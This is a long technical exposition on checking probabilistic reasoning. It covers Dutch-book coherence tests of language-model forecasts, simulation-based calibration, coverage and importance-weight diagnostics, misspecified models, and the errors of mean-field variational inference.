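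The other direction uses geometry. For A and "not A", the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent probabilities are the points on the line segment between them. The stated point (0.6, 0.5) lies off the segment, so a line can separate it from every coherent point, and that line's coefficients give the stakes of a Dutch book. Andrews (2026) emphasises in *Revealed Rationality* that a set of answers that passes this test cannot fail any other coherence test applied to it.

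### Finding the largest guaranteed loss

Incoherence is harder to see when it involves more than two statements. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a system gives each of them 40%. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but all three add up to 120%.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, find the best bets against a set of answers by solving a linear program. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, negative for selling, to achieve

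profit = max over stakes of [min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

The limit on the total stake keeps the profit finite. In the election, the bettor sells a third of a ticket on each candidate, takes in $0.40 and pays out $0.333, for a profit of $0.067. For the probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the profit is $0.05.

This profit is also the smallest amount by which we can limit the change to each probability and still make them all coherent. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, for example, become 0.55 and 0.45. Since exact inference in one model always gives coherent answers, at least one of the stated probabilities must differ from the exact posterior by 0.05 or more. The check therefore gives a lower bound on the approximation error even when nobody can compute the exact posterior, but it gives no upper bound, because coherent answers can all be wrong.

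Computers solve linear programs quickly, but the number of outcomes in this one can grow very quickly. Andrews and Sarkar sort a stock's daily return into four ranges, which gives four outcomes for one day, 256 for four days and about a trillion for twenty. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) cites the result that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding satisfiability. A faster check considers bets on only a few statements at a time. A hundred statements contain 161,700 groups of three, each with at most eight outcomes. Checking every group would catch the three candidates at 40% each, but not four candidates at 30% each.

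### Why approximate answers disagree

Approximate answers can be incoherent because programs often compute each one separately. The program estimated the 69% probability of a worn bearing from 30 random draws. Suppose it used 30 new draws to estimate the probability of a good one. With each estimate off by about eight percentage points, their sum would typically miss 100% by about twelve. If the program used the same 30 draws for both, the estimates would always add up to exactly 100%. Each would be just as inaccurate as before, but they would come from one approximate distribution.

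A language model likewise generates each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that training objectives mostly score a model's behaviour on each input independently. Such an objective does not directly penalise a model for assigning 60% to A in one conversation and 50% to "not A" in another.

Dragonevskiy shows that even perfect training on such an objective can leave answers incoherent. Suppose half of the training text comes from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, and the first group wrote 60% of the formal text and 40% of the informal text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% after a formal question and 40% after an informal one. A bettor who buys a ticket at $0.40 and sells it at $0.60 makes $0.20 whether or not the claim is true,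 and more data of the same kind would not close the gap.

### Consistency checks on language models

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence in 15 language models, using 100 combinations of a stock and a date. Each prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of the four ranges or a combination of them. The researchers asked about each of the 14 resulting events in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the Mistral model's 14 probabilities coherent would therefore require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points, on average.

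Most of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence did not come from randomness, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks made the incoherence worse. One of the most damaging was a note from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but whose "gut says the probability is around 70%". When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. They ran these variations on only one model, but Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar effect in a smaller test. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, they gave three models 30 sets of related questions about future events. When the questions were asked in separate chats, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. The models could apply the rules when they could see their earlier answers. Within one chat,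 the share of sets that allowed a Dutch book fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Coherence would be more useful if it also predicted accuracy. In the stock test, the more coherent models seemed to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the models' incoherence and their Brier scores. However, some of the models may have learned the actual returns in training, which would distort the comparison.

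Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasters built on eight language models. They took questions from prediction websites and generated others from news articles, then combined them into groups that tested ten rules of probability. They scored each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee against a market based on the log score. Under this measure, the same error scores higher when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Giving an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5 scores 0.010, their threshold for failing a check. Giving them 0.89 and 0.01 scores 0.057, although that sum is also off by 0.10.

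The table gives results for five of the ten checks. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations also had worse Brier scores. The last column shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed each check. Each cell gives the result for the website questions first, then the result for the news questions.

| Check | Rule | Correlation with Brier score | Failures by o1-mini |
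|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 / −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | 0.57 / 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 / 0.54 | 24% / 23% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 / 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 / −0.11 | 47% / 45% |
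| All ten combined | | 0.62 / 0.49 | |

The conditional check looks like a good stand-in for accuracy. With ten checks and few forecasters, the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck, but this one was high on both sets of questions. The combined consistency score is less impressive, because its correlations with the forecasters' Brier scores (0.62 and 0.49) were not far above those for their error rates on a general-knowledge test (0.55 and 0.38). Much of the relation between consistency and accuracy may reflect that better models do better on both.

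### Updating on evidence and the martingale test

Bayes' rule also determines how probabilities should change when evidence arrives. Filbry and colleagues tested whether models follow it in invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior, the formulas for the likelihoods and the results so far, and compared its answers with the exact posterior. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models diverged widely from it. By the end, they gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior.

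In a harder version, the likelihoods had no exact formula. The models correctly identified the need for a simulation, but they had no way to run one, and some of their answers contained invented results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the reference posterior. These tasks show that a model can calculate a posterior when given every formula, but they don't show whether it can judge how strongly a news story should change a forecast.

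Another test uses simulated data instead of real evidence. Suppose a system with a flat prior has seen one trial, a success, and so gives the next trial a two-thirds chance of success. Simulate that trial using the system's own probability. Two times in three, the simulated trial succeeds and the forecast for the following one rises to 3/4. One time in three, it fails and the forecast drops to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as the original forecast. This is the martingale property. A system's own simulated data contain no new information about the world, so they may change its forecast in any one run but not on average. If the forecast rose to 0.85 after a simulated success, the average would be 0.73, and the system's forecast would have risen on average without any new evidence.

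Bayesian inference must satisfy the property whenever the order of the data doesn't matter, as with patients in a trial. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the model violates the property, the simulated patients can change the conclusion about the drug, and the prediction can depend on the order in which the company simulates them.

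Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They showed each model 50 simulated coin flips, with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had it continue the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 flips, possibly because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it will make at least one in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property.

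These experiments are evidence against the claim that language models perform Bayesian inference whenever they learn from examples in a prompt. But the models are old, the data were artificial, and the researchers did not test the kind of explicit reasoning that helped so much in the protein worlds. Estimating forecasts from samples also adds noise. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids this noise by reading the probabilities directly from the model's output distribution.

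### How much coherence is worth

Coherent forecasts can be badly calibrated. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 90% for rain and 10% for a dry day every morning is coherent, but his mean Brier score is 0.57, compared with 0.21 for the almanac. Calibrated forecasts can also be incoherent. If a weather service takes its rain forecasts from the barometer, which gives 80% or 5%, and its dry-day forecasts from the almanac, which always gives 70%, both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but they add up to 150% on mornings when the barometer gives 80%.

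A system can pass many consistency checks by being uninformative. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules. A system can also pass many checks by being extremely confident. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites evidence that larger models violate the rules of probability less often than smaller ones. But when Dragonevskiy measured a model with 7 billion parameters, it showed near-zero incoherence on most checks while giving near-certain answers to almost all questions, including those about fictional objects.

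Moving stated probabilities to the nearest coherent point lowers their total Brier score in every possible outcome, by at least the square of the distance moved, though the gain is often tiny. For example, if a system gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5, moving them to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total from 0.41 to 0.405 if A happens and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. The guarantee covers only the total, so an individual score can still get worse. If A happens, the score for A rises from 0.16 to 0.20.

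This may be why Paleka and colleagues gained so little when they enforced consistency. They built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini a group of related questions, adjusts the answers until they are consistent, and returns the adjusted forecast. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the program enforced, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

Incoherence of 0.002 hardly matters to a user who asks one question and has nobody betting against them. Larger incoherence matters if the wording of a question can change a decision. Suppose a manager cancels any project with more than a 45% chance of failure. She would continue a project if she asked for its chance of success and got 60%, but cancel it if she asked for its chance of failure and got 50%.

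### Logical induction

Full coherence can also require knowledge that a reasoner doesn't have. Arithmetic determines whether the ten-billionth digit of π is a 7, so a distribution consistent with arithmetic must give that claim a probability of either 0 or 1. A reasoner who hasn't computed the digit does better to give it 10%.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a reasoner with limited computing can meet. Each day the reasoner sets prices for mathematical statements, while a slow proof process settles more and more of them. Polynomial-time programs called traders bet at these prices. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader may therefore exploit incoherent prices for a while, but not forever.

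Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this standard and prove that its prices converge to a coherent distribution. On any given day, the prices can still be incoherent, and the theorem gives no practical bound on how long this lasts. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Logical induction therefore explains well why sensible reasoners can be temporarily incoherent, but an engineer cannot use it to decide how much incoherence to accept in a system she is about to release.

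### Training for coherence

The most direct way to train a model for coherence is to add a penalty for inconsistent answers. Pres and colleagues propose a loss of this kind and keep the usual loss term that rewards correct answers, because otherwise the model could avoid the penalty by giving trivial answers.

Dragonevskiy's experiments, reported in a single-author preprint, show why that second term matters. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on factual questions and penalised it by the profit a bettor could guarantee from pairs of its answers. On new questions, the median incoherence between statements and their negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. Some of these models gave 50% to everything, and others gave extreme, mutually consistent probabilities that had little to do with the truth.

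Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. In ten new runs, the median incoherence fell to 0.0015, and the model answered 85% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83% after ordinary training. The Brier penalty alone also reduced incoherence between statements and their negations, but only the betting penalty reduced it between answers to the same question in different formats. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the same method eliminated the measured incoherence on negations, but one of the four runs collapsed on factual questions, so the small model's settings did not carry over reliably.

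Training can also improve coherence without targeting it. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found fewer violations on the checks from Paleka and colleagues. He also reports that Kim and colleagues (2026) targeted coherence directly, by fine-tuning with a consistency penalty, and reduced violations of the martingale property. But there is little evidence yet that coherence training makes forecasts of real events more accurate.

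## Testing whether the computed posterior is the right one

A program can give consistent answers and still compute the wrong posterior. An engineer can rarely compare its output with the exact posterior, but she can simulate cases from her own model, where she knows the true answers. She can then check whether the program finds those answers as often as exact inference would.

One simulated case is not enough to test whether the computed posterior is right. A 95% interval from exact inference misses the true value in one case out of 20, while intervals from a faulty program that makes them much too wide will nearly always contain it.

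### Simulation-based calibration

The standard test is simulation-based calibration, which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) set out in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. Suppose a thermometer has an unknown offset. The prior for the offset is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a test reading in ice water equals the offset plus noise, also with standard deviation 1. The exact posterior after a reading y is a bell curve with mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.71. To test a program that is meant to compute this posterior, the engineer does the following:

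1. She draws a true offset from the prior, say 0.8.
2. She simulates a reading from a thermometer with that offset, say 1.4.
3. She runs the program on the reading and takes nine independent draws from the posterior it computes.
4. She counts how many of the nine draws are below 0.8. This count, from 0 to 9, is the rank of the true value.
5. She repeats all this 1,000 times and plots a histogram of the ranks.

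If the program is exact, each rank should come up about 100 times. Given the reading, the true offset is itself a draw from the exact posterior, so it and the nine computed draws are ten independent draws from the same distribution. The true offset is therefore equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The count for any given rank will fall outside the range from about 76 to 124 by chance only one time in a hundred.

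The same argument works for any number of draws and any quantity calculated from the parameters. It also works for yes-or-no unknowns, such as whether a bearing is worn, if the engineer breaks ties at random.

Most of the computing time goes to running the program on every simulated dataset. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 datasets in most of their experiments and 1,000 in the largest, and needed at most a few hours on a computing cluster. A few simulations are enough to catch gross errors. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes a single test case and the full procedure as two ends of a spectrum, so someone with a slow program can choose a number of simulations in between.

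### How to read the histogram

A U-shaped histogram usually means that the computed posteriors are too narrow. If the program reports a third of the correct standard deviation, the true offset often lies outside the range of the nine draws, and ranks 0 and 9 each occur 31% of the time instead of 10%. A hump in the middle means that the posteriors are too wide. If the program reports twice the correct standard deviation, ranks 0 and 9 each occur about 2% of the time.

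A sloping histogram indicates bias. If the draws are too high by one posterior standard deviation, 34% of the true values get rank 0 and fewer than 2% get rank 9. The slope is easy to misread, because too many low ranks mean the program's estimates are too high.

A U shape can also come from draws that resemble one another. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard method of sampling from a posterior, makes each draw by randomly changing the previous one. In the extreme case of nine identical draws, the true value is always below or above all of them. Talts and colleagues therefore keep only draws that are far enough apart in the sequence to be nearly independent, such as every tenth one.

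The test compares the whole program with the simulator, so it detects coding mistakes as well as poor approximations. Talts and colleagues simulated data with a prior standard deviation of 10 but fitted a model with a prior standard deviation of 1, and the histogram was U-shaped even though the computation was accurate. The histogram alone cannot show whether the fault is in the simulator, the model code or the algorithm.

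Small errors may not show up in a rank histogram. Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximation called INLA on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. With 1,000 simulations, every bar was within the range expected by chance, but a cumulative plot of the same ranks showed slightly too many low ones. They still considered the approximation good for Kenya, where about 5.4% of people had HIV, but not for a country with a prevalence of 0.1%, where most samples would contain no cases.

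### Programs that ignore the data

A program that ignores the reading and always returns the prior passes the rank test because, like the almanac forecaster, it is calibrated on average. Its ranks are too often high when the reading is high and too often low when the reading is low, but these errors cancel in the histogram.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that the engineer can remove this blind spot, which many researchers had considered unavoidable, by also ranking a quantity that depends on the data. The most useful such quantity is the likelihood of the simulated data. She calculates it for the true offset and for each of the nine draws, then ranks those ten numbers. The true offset tends to be closer to the reading than a draw from the prior, so it has the higher likelihood in about 70% of comparisons. With draws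 from the exact posterior, the figure would be 50%.

Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two correlated unknowns and three data points. When a program returned the prior instead of the posterior, the likelihood ranks were clearly wrong after a handful of simulations. When a program skipped one data point, it took about 20 simulations. When the program skipped one point out of 20, the computed posterior was nearly right, so the likelihood of the whole dataset showed little sign of the error even after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the skipped point alone still revealed the error fairly quickly.

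Likelihood ranks can also reveal wrong correlations. Modrák and colleagues tested a program that got the distribution of each of two unknowns right but wrongly treated them as independent. The ranks of the individual unknowns looked perfect, and the likelihood ranks were the first to show a serious problem. This matters for mean-field variational inference, which cannot represent correlations because the distribution it fits treats all unknowns as independent.

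In principle, data-dependent quantities can reveal any error. Modrák and colleagues prove that if the computed posterior is wrong, the ranks of the ratio of the exact posterior density to the computed one will not be uniform. Calculating this ratio requires knowing the exact posterior, but the likelihood is an important part of it.

The likelihood does not always reveal an error soonest, though. In a program based on a question from users of the modelling software Stan, an exponent in one formula was off by one. The ranks of one parameter and of the prior density showed the mistake much sooner than the ranks of the likelihood did. Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking each parameter, the likelihood of all the data and a few quantities that matter for the application. Ranking many more would mostly add false alarms.

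### Coverage tests and randomly placed regions

Coverage tests use the same simulations but check intervals or regions instead of ranks. For each simulated dataset, the engineer finds the region that contains 95% of the computed posterior and records whether the true value lies inside. The expected coverage is the share of datasets for which it does. She repeats the calculation for 50%, 80% and other levels. If a program reports a third of the correct standard deviation, its 95% intervals cover the true offset only 49% of the time.

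Coverage tests with several unknowns usually use the region where the computed density is highest. This requires an approximation whose density can be calculated, not just one that can be sampled. A program that returns the prior passes this test, as it does the basic rank test. The test also averages over datasets, so if intervals always contain the true value on easy datasets but do so only 90% of the time on equally common hard ones, they pass as 95% intervals.

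In 2023, Lemos, Coogan and colleagues proposed tests of accuracy with random points (TARP), a method that needs only draws from the computed posterior. For each simulated dataset, the engineer picks a random reference point in the space of unknowns and draws a sphere around it that passes through the true value. She records the share of the computed draws that lies inside the sphere. If the posterior is exact, this share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, apart from rounding, because the true value's distance from the reference point is equally likely to have any rank among the draws' distances.

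TARP can test many unknowns together, and trying new reference points doesn't require running the program again. But to catch a program that returns the prior, she has to pick points that depend on the data. In the thermometer example, centring the region on the simulated reading amounts to ranking the likelihood, since offsets closer to the reading have a higher likelihood. The result also depends on how she measures distance. If one unknown is in millimetres and another in kilometres, the first will dominate the distance unless she rescales them.

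### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

Coverage tests have exposed a widespread problem in simulation-based inference, which scientists use when they can simulate data from a model but can't calculate the likelihood, as in many models of epidemics or particle collisions. Most current methods train a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and data.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, compared the main methods:

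- Neural posterior estimation trains a network to output the posterior directly.
- Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to distinguish matching pairs of parameters and data from shuffled ones, and derives the posterior from its output.
- Sequential versions of both concentrate the simulations on parameters that look plausible given the observed data.
- Sequential neural likelihood learns the likelihood instead.
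- Approximate Bayesian computation uses no network in its basic form and keeps the simulated parameters whose data came close to the observed data.

All of the methods could produce overconfident posteriors. Averaging the posteriors of several separately trained networks made the results more reliable but did not guarantee calibration.

Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* that a poorly trained network tends to produce posteriors that are too wide, because the log score heavily penalizes giving the true parameters a low probability. But that penalty applies only to the simulations used in training. A flexible network can overfit those simulations and become overconfident on new data, so its coverage has to be tested on fresh simulations.

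Delaunoy's (2024) thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, builds on this comparison and argues that overconfidence does more harm in science than underconfidence, because a posterior that is too narrow can rule out the right theory, while one that is too wide may fail to rule out a wrong one. The thesis develops a remedy called balancing. For neural ratio estimation, balancing penalises the classifier unless its average probability of "matching" on matching pairs and its average on shuffled pairs add up to 1, as they would for a perfect classifier. In Delaunoy's experiments, balanced methods were often close to calibrated or underconfident. Where simulations take too much computation to produce many training examples, he instead uses Bayesian neural networks, which also reduced overconfidence.

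### Checking the importance weights

The tests so far average over every dataset that the prior makes plausible, but an engineer with real data wants to know whether the program works on those. If she can calculate the likelihood, the prior density and the density of the approximation, she can give each draw θ an importance weight:

w = likelihood(θ) × prior(θ) / approximate posterior(θ)

If the approximation were exact, all the weights would be equal. A few very large weights mean that the approximation gives too little probability to regions that matter. The Pareto-k diagnostic fits a curve to the largest weights to estimate how slowly their tail falls off. When k is positive, the probability of a weight above t shrinks roughly as t^(−1/k), so a larger k means more extreme weights. Li and colleagues accept the weighted draws if k is at most 0.7 and there are more than about 2,000 draws.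 Above 0.7, the number of draws needed for a reliable estimate soon becomes impractical.

For a bell-shaped posterior with one unknown, k = 1 − s², where s is the approximation's standard deviation divided by the correct one, and s is below 1. The program that reports a third of the correct standard deviation has a k of 0.89 and fails. One that reports 60% of it has a k of 0.64 and passes, although its 95% intervals cover the true value only 76% of the time. A good k therefore supports the weighted draws, not the original approximation, so the engineer should report the weighted results.

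The diagnostic needs only one likelihood calculation per draw and no further runs of the program, but it can't be used for simulators without a computable likelihood. It can also miss a second peak of the posterior if none of the draws land there.

Li and colleagues use it to divide the work when there are tens of thousands of datasets. A neural network handles every dataset that resembles its training simulations. The others get importance weights, and only those with a k above 0.7 go on to MCMC, which is slower but more reliable.

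### Testing near the observed data

Simulation-based calibration can focus on the observed data. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the posterior from one set of data can serve as the prior for the next. The engineer draws an offset from the posterior computed for her real reading, simulates a second reading from it, and runs the program on both readings together. Over many repetitions, the rank of the drawn offset among the new posterior draws should be uniformly distributed.

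Testing on datasets simulated from the prior and testing around a particular dataset can give very different results. Säilynoja and colleagues tested two mathematically equivalent ways of writing a model with 50 groups of five observations each. Over 500 datasets simulated from the prior, the ranks showed no problem with either version. They then ran 500 simulations around a dataset in which the groups differed greatly, and the second version failed. Around a dataset with similar groups and noisy observations, the first version failed instead and often overestimated the differences between groups.

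A failure under the prior can also be irrelevant to the data being analyzed. For a model of the numbers of hares and lynxes trapped in Canada, the ordinary test took 6.5 hours to run 250 simulations and indicated a possible problem, but many of the simulated populations were unrealistic and hard to fit. The test around the historical data ran 500 simulations in 2.5 hours and found no problem.

The test takes only seconds for neural networks that output a posterior almost instantly, though it required a network that could handle datasets twice the original size. For one neuroscience model, such a network passed the ordinary test but was badly miscalibrated for one parameter on both real datasets tested.

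Passing simulation-based calibration is necessary but not sufficient for the posterior to be right. A program that always returns the prior would still produce uniform ranks for the parameters, so the engineer should also rank the likelihood.

### Widening intervals that fail the test

If the program fails and nothing better is affordable, the simulations can also be used to correct it. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) propose a simple method in *Approximate posterior recalibration*. For each simulated dataset, they calculate

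z = (true value − computed posterior mean) / computed posterior standard deviation

For exact posteriors, z has a standard deviation of 1 across the simulations. If it is 3, the true values lie three times as far from the computed means as the program implies. Cai and colleagues then multiply each draw's distance from the mean by 3 when they run the program on the real data.

They first tested this on the same kind of model as the thermometer, after deliberately making the posterior three times too narrow. The method estimated a factor of 3.08, and the widened 95% intervals covered the true value 95.1% of the time. They then applied a fast variational method to a standard example about the effects of coaching in eight schools. The estimated factor was 2.48, and the widened 95% intervals covered the average effect 95.8% of the time. Part of this widening compensated for posterior means that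 were wrong by varying amounts. Widening an interval does not correct its center, so coverage was right on average but individual intervals could still be in the wrong place.

The method adjusts one quantity at a time, so it doesn't correct the correlations between unknowns. It also can't restore information that the program ignored. For example, if the program returns the prior, z already has a standard deviation of 1 and the method changes nothing.

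Cai and colleagues show that estimating the factor only from parameters that are plausible given the real data, if done in the obvious way, damages even an exact posterior. After a thermometer reading of 1, the exact posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. If the engineer draws the simulated offsets from this posterior but analyses each simulated reading with the original prior, the simulated offsets average 0.5 and the new estimates average only 0.25. Correcting this apparent bias and the spread changes the posterior's mean to 0.75 and its standard deviation to 0.61, which makes it both shifted and overconfident. The test by Säilynoja and colleagues avoids the problem because it includes the real data in every new analysis.

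### When the model is wrong

All the tests that simulate data draw it from the model, so they can't show whether the model describes the world. The importance weights have the same limit, because they compare the approximation with the model's own posterior. Suppose the model assumes the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 1, but it is actually 2, and the engineer takes 100 readings. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.1, but the estimate is typically off by 0.2, so the 95% intervals contain the true offset only 67% of the time. A correct program will pass every test and still give her these intervals. More readings won't help, because the reported and actual errors shrink at the same rate.

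Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a general version of this in 2012. With one unknown and n data points, the posterior variance approaches 1/(nH), where H is the average curvature of the model's log-likelihood at its peak. The actual variance of the estimate approaches J/(nH²), where J is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope across data points. If the model is right, J equals H and the two variances agree. In the thermometer example, H is 1 and J is 4, so exact inference is overconfident, giving a standard deviation half the actual one.

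Detecting this requires real data. Modrák and colleagues recommend combining simulation-based calibration with posterior predictive checks, in which the engineer simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with her observations. Here, her readings would be spread twice as widely as the simulated ones. The risk is especially large with complex simulators. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) warn in *Simulation-Based Inference* that results can suffer severely if no parameter setting produces data like those observed.

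One proposed remedy is to give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

In the thermometer example, η = 1/4 makes 100 readings count as 25, so the posterior standard deviation rises to 0.2 and the intervals again contain the true value 95% of the time.

Grünwald and van Ommen made an influential case for this in 2017. In their simulations, about half of the data points had no noise and the rest were noisy, but the models assumed the same noise everywhere. Standard Bayesian inference preferred needlessly complicated relations and predicted poorly, even though the correct simple relation was among the candidates. A smaller η largely solved the problem. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by how well the resulting posterior predicts each data point from the earlier ones. It scores the individual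 predictions of parameter values that are plausible under that posterior, not only their average prediction.

A single power can't correct every quantity. If the engineer has two thermometers and only one is noisier than she assumed, η = 1/4 corrects the intervals for that one but makes the other's twice as wide as they should be. The right power is also hard to find. Wu and Martin compared several methods of choosing it in 2023 and found that a method aimed directly at coverage tended to do best, but that some models were too wrong for any method to restore coverage.

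McLatchie, Fong and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with moderate or large samples, down-weighting the likelihood also has almost no effect on predictions. With 100 readings, setting η = 1/4 raises the standard deviation of the thermometer model's prediction for the next reading only from 1.005 to 1.02, when the correct figure is 2. Estimating the noise from the readings would fix both the predictions and the intervals for the offset, so it is worth trying to improve the model before weakening the likelihood.

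## Replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution

When a posterior is too complicated to compute, an engineer can choose a family of simpler distributions and use the member closest to the posterior. This turns inference into an optimisation problem, which is usually much faster to solve than drawing samples. The error is often predictable, because it depends on which features of the posterior the family cannot represent and on how the engineer measures closeness.

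### Fitting independent distributions to correlated unknowns

Suppose the engineer wants to know how far two machine parts deviate from their nominal weights, in grams. Before any measurement, the two deviations are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.9. She puts both parts on a scale together, and the scale's error has a variance of 0.21. From the reading, she learns a lot about the sum of the deviations but nothing about their difference. In the exact posterior, each deviation has a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, because if one part is heavier than she thought, the other is probably lighter.

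Mean-field variational inference replaces this posterior p with a distribution q that treats the deviations as independent. It picks the q with the smallest reverse KL divergence, which is the average of ln(q/p) over draws from q. Let p be Gaussian with mean μ, and let Λ be the inverse of its covariance matrix. If q is Gaussian with mean m and variances dᵢ, then

KL(q‖p) = ½ [(μ − m)ᵀ Λ (μ − m) + Σᵢ (Λᵢᵢ dᵢ − ln dᵢ)] + constant

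The first term is zero when m = μ, so the fitted means are correct. Setting the derivative with respect to dᵢ to zero gives Λᵢᵢ = 1/dᵢ. Each fitted variance dᵢ is therefore the reciprocal of the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix Λ.

For the two parts, both diagonal entries of Λ are 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26, so both fitted variances are 0.19. The fitted 95% interval for one deviation extends 0.85 grams on either side of the mean instead of 1.96, and contains only 61% of the exact posterior's probability. That percentage would be 91% for a correlation of −0.5 and 22% for −0.99.

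The 0.19 is how uncertain the engineer would be about one part's weight if she knew the other's exactly. She doesn't know it, so the interval is too narrow.

### Underconfident on familiar inputs, overconfident on unusual ones

The errors are different if she wants to predict a new weighing rather than estimate the weight of each part. If she weighs the parts together again, as she has already done, the prediction depends on the sum of the deviations. The exact variance of that sum is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.20, but the fitted variance is 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. The approximation is therefore too cautious, and its 95% interval holds 99.3% of the exact probability. If she instead puts the parts on opposite pans of a balance, which she hasn't done before, the prediction depends on the difference of the deviations. The exact variance is then 3.80, but the fitted variance is still 0.38, so the approximation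 is far too confident and its 95% interval holds only 46% of the exact probability.

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this pattern is general in Bayesian linear regression. They assume that the output is a weighted sum of P inputs plus Gaussian noise with known variance σ², that the weights have independent Gaussian priors with the same known variance, 1/α, and that the model is correct. They also assume that the inputs average zero, though the proof of the main theorem doesn't use this.

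The theorem compares the variance of predictions, leaving out the noise, averaged over the N training inputs. For any covariance matrix A of the weights, this average is

(σ²/N) × [tr(ΛA) − α tr(A)]

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If A is the exact covariance, tr(ΛA) equals P. If A holds the mean-field variances, each dᵢΛᵢᵢ equals 1, so tr(ΛA) is again P. Only the second term differs. Mean-field inference never overestimates the total variance of the weights, tr(A), so it subtracts less and never underestimates the average predictive variance on the training inputs. In the example, the total variance is 2 in the exact posterior and 0.38 in the fitted one, and the formula gives the gap of 0.18 between 0.20 and 0.38.

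If test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the average predictive variance is proportional to the total variance of the weights, and mean-field inference is overconfident. Odgers and colleagues show that the ratios of fitted to exact predictive variance along the principal axes of the posterior always average 1, so an overestimate along one axis comes with an underestimate along another. In the example, the ratios are 1.9 for the sum and 0.1 for the difference.

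This link makes the problem worse in models with many weights. Suppose every weight has a prior variance of 1, the training inputs all lie along one diagonal direction, and the data reduce the variance in that direction to 0.01. With two weights, the fitted variance in that direction is about 0.02. With 1,024 weights it is 0.91, a reduction of only 9%, although the data have reduced the true posterior variance by 99%. As the number of weights grows, the fitted variance approaches the prior variance, provided that the data's information about that direction stays fixed.

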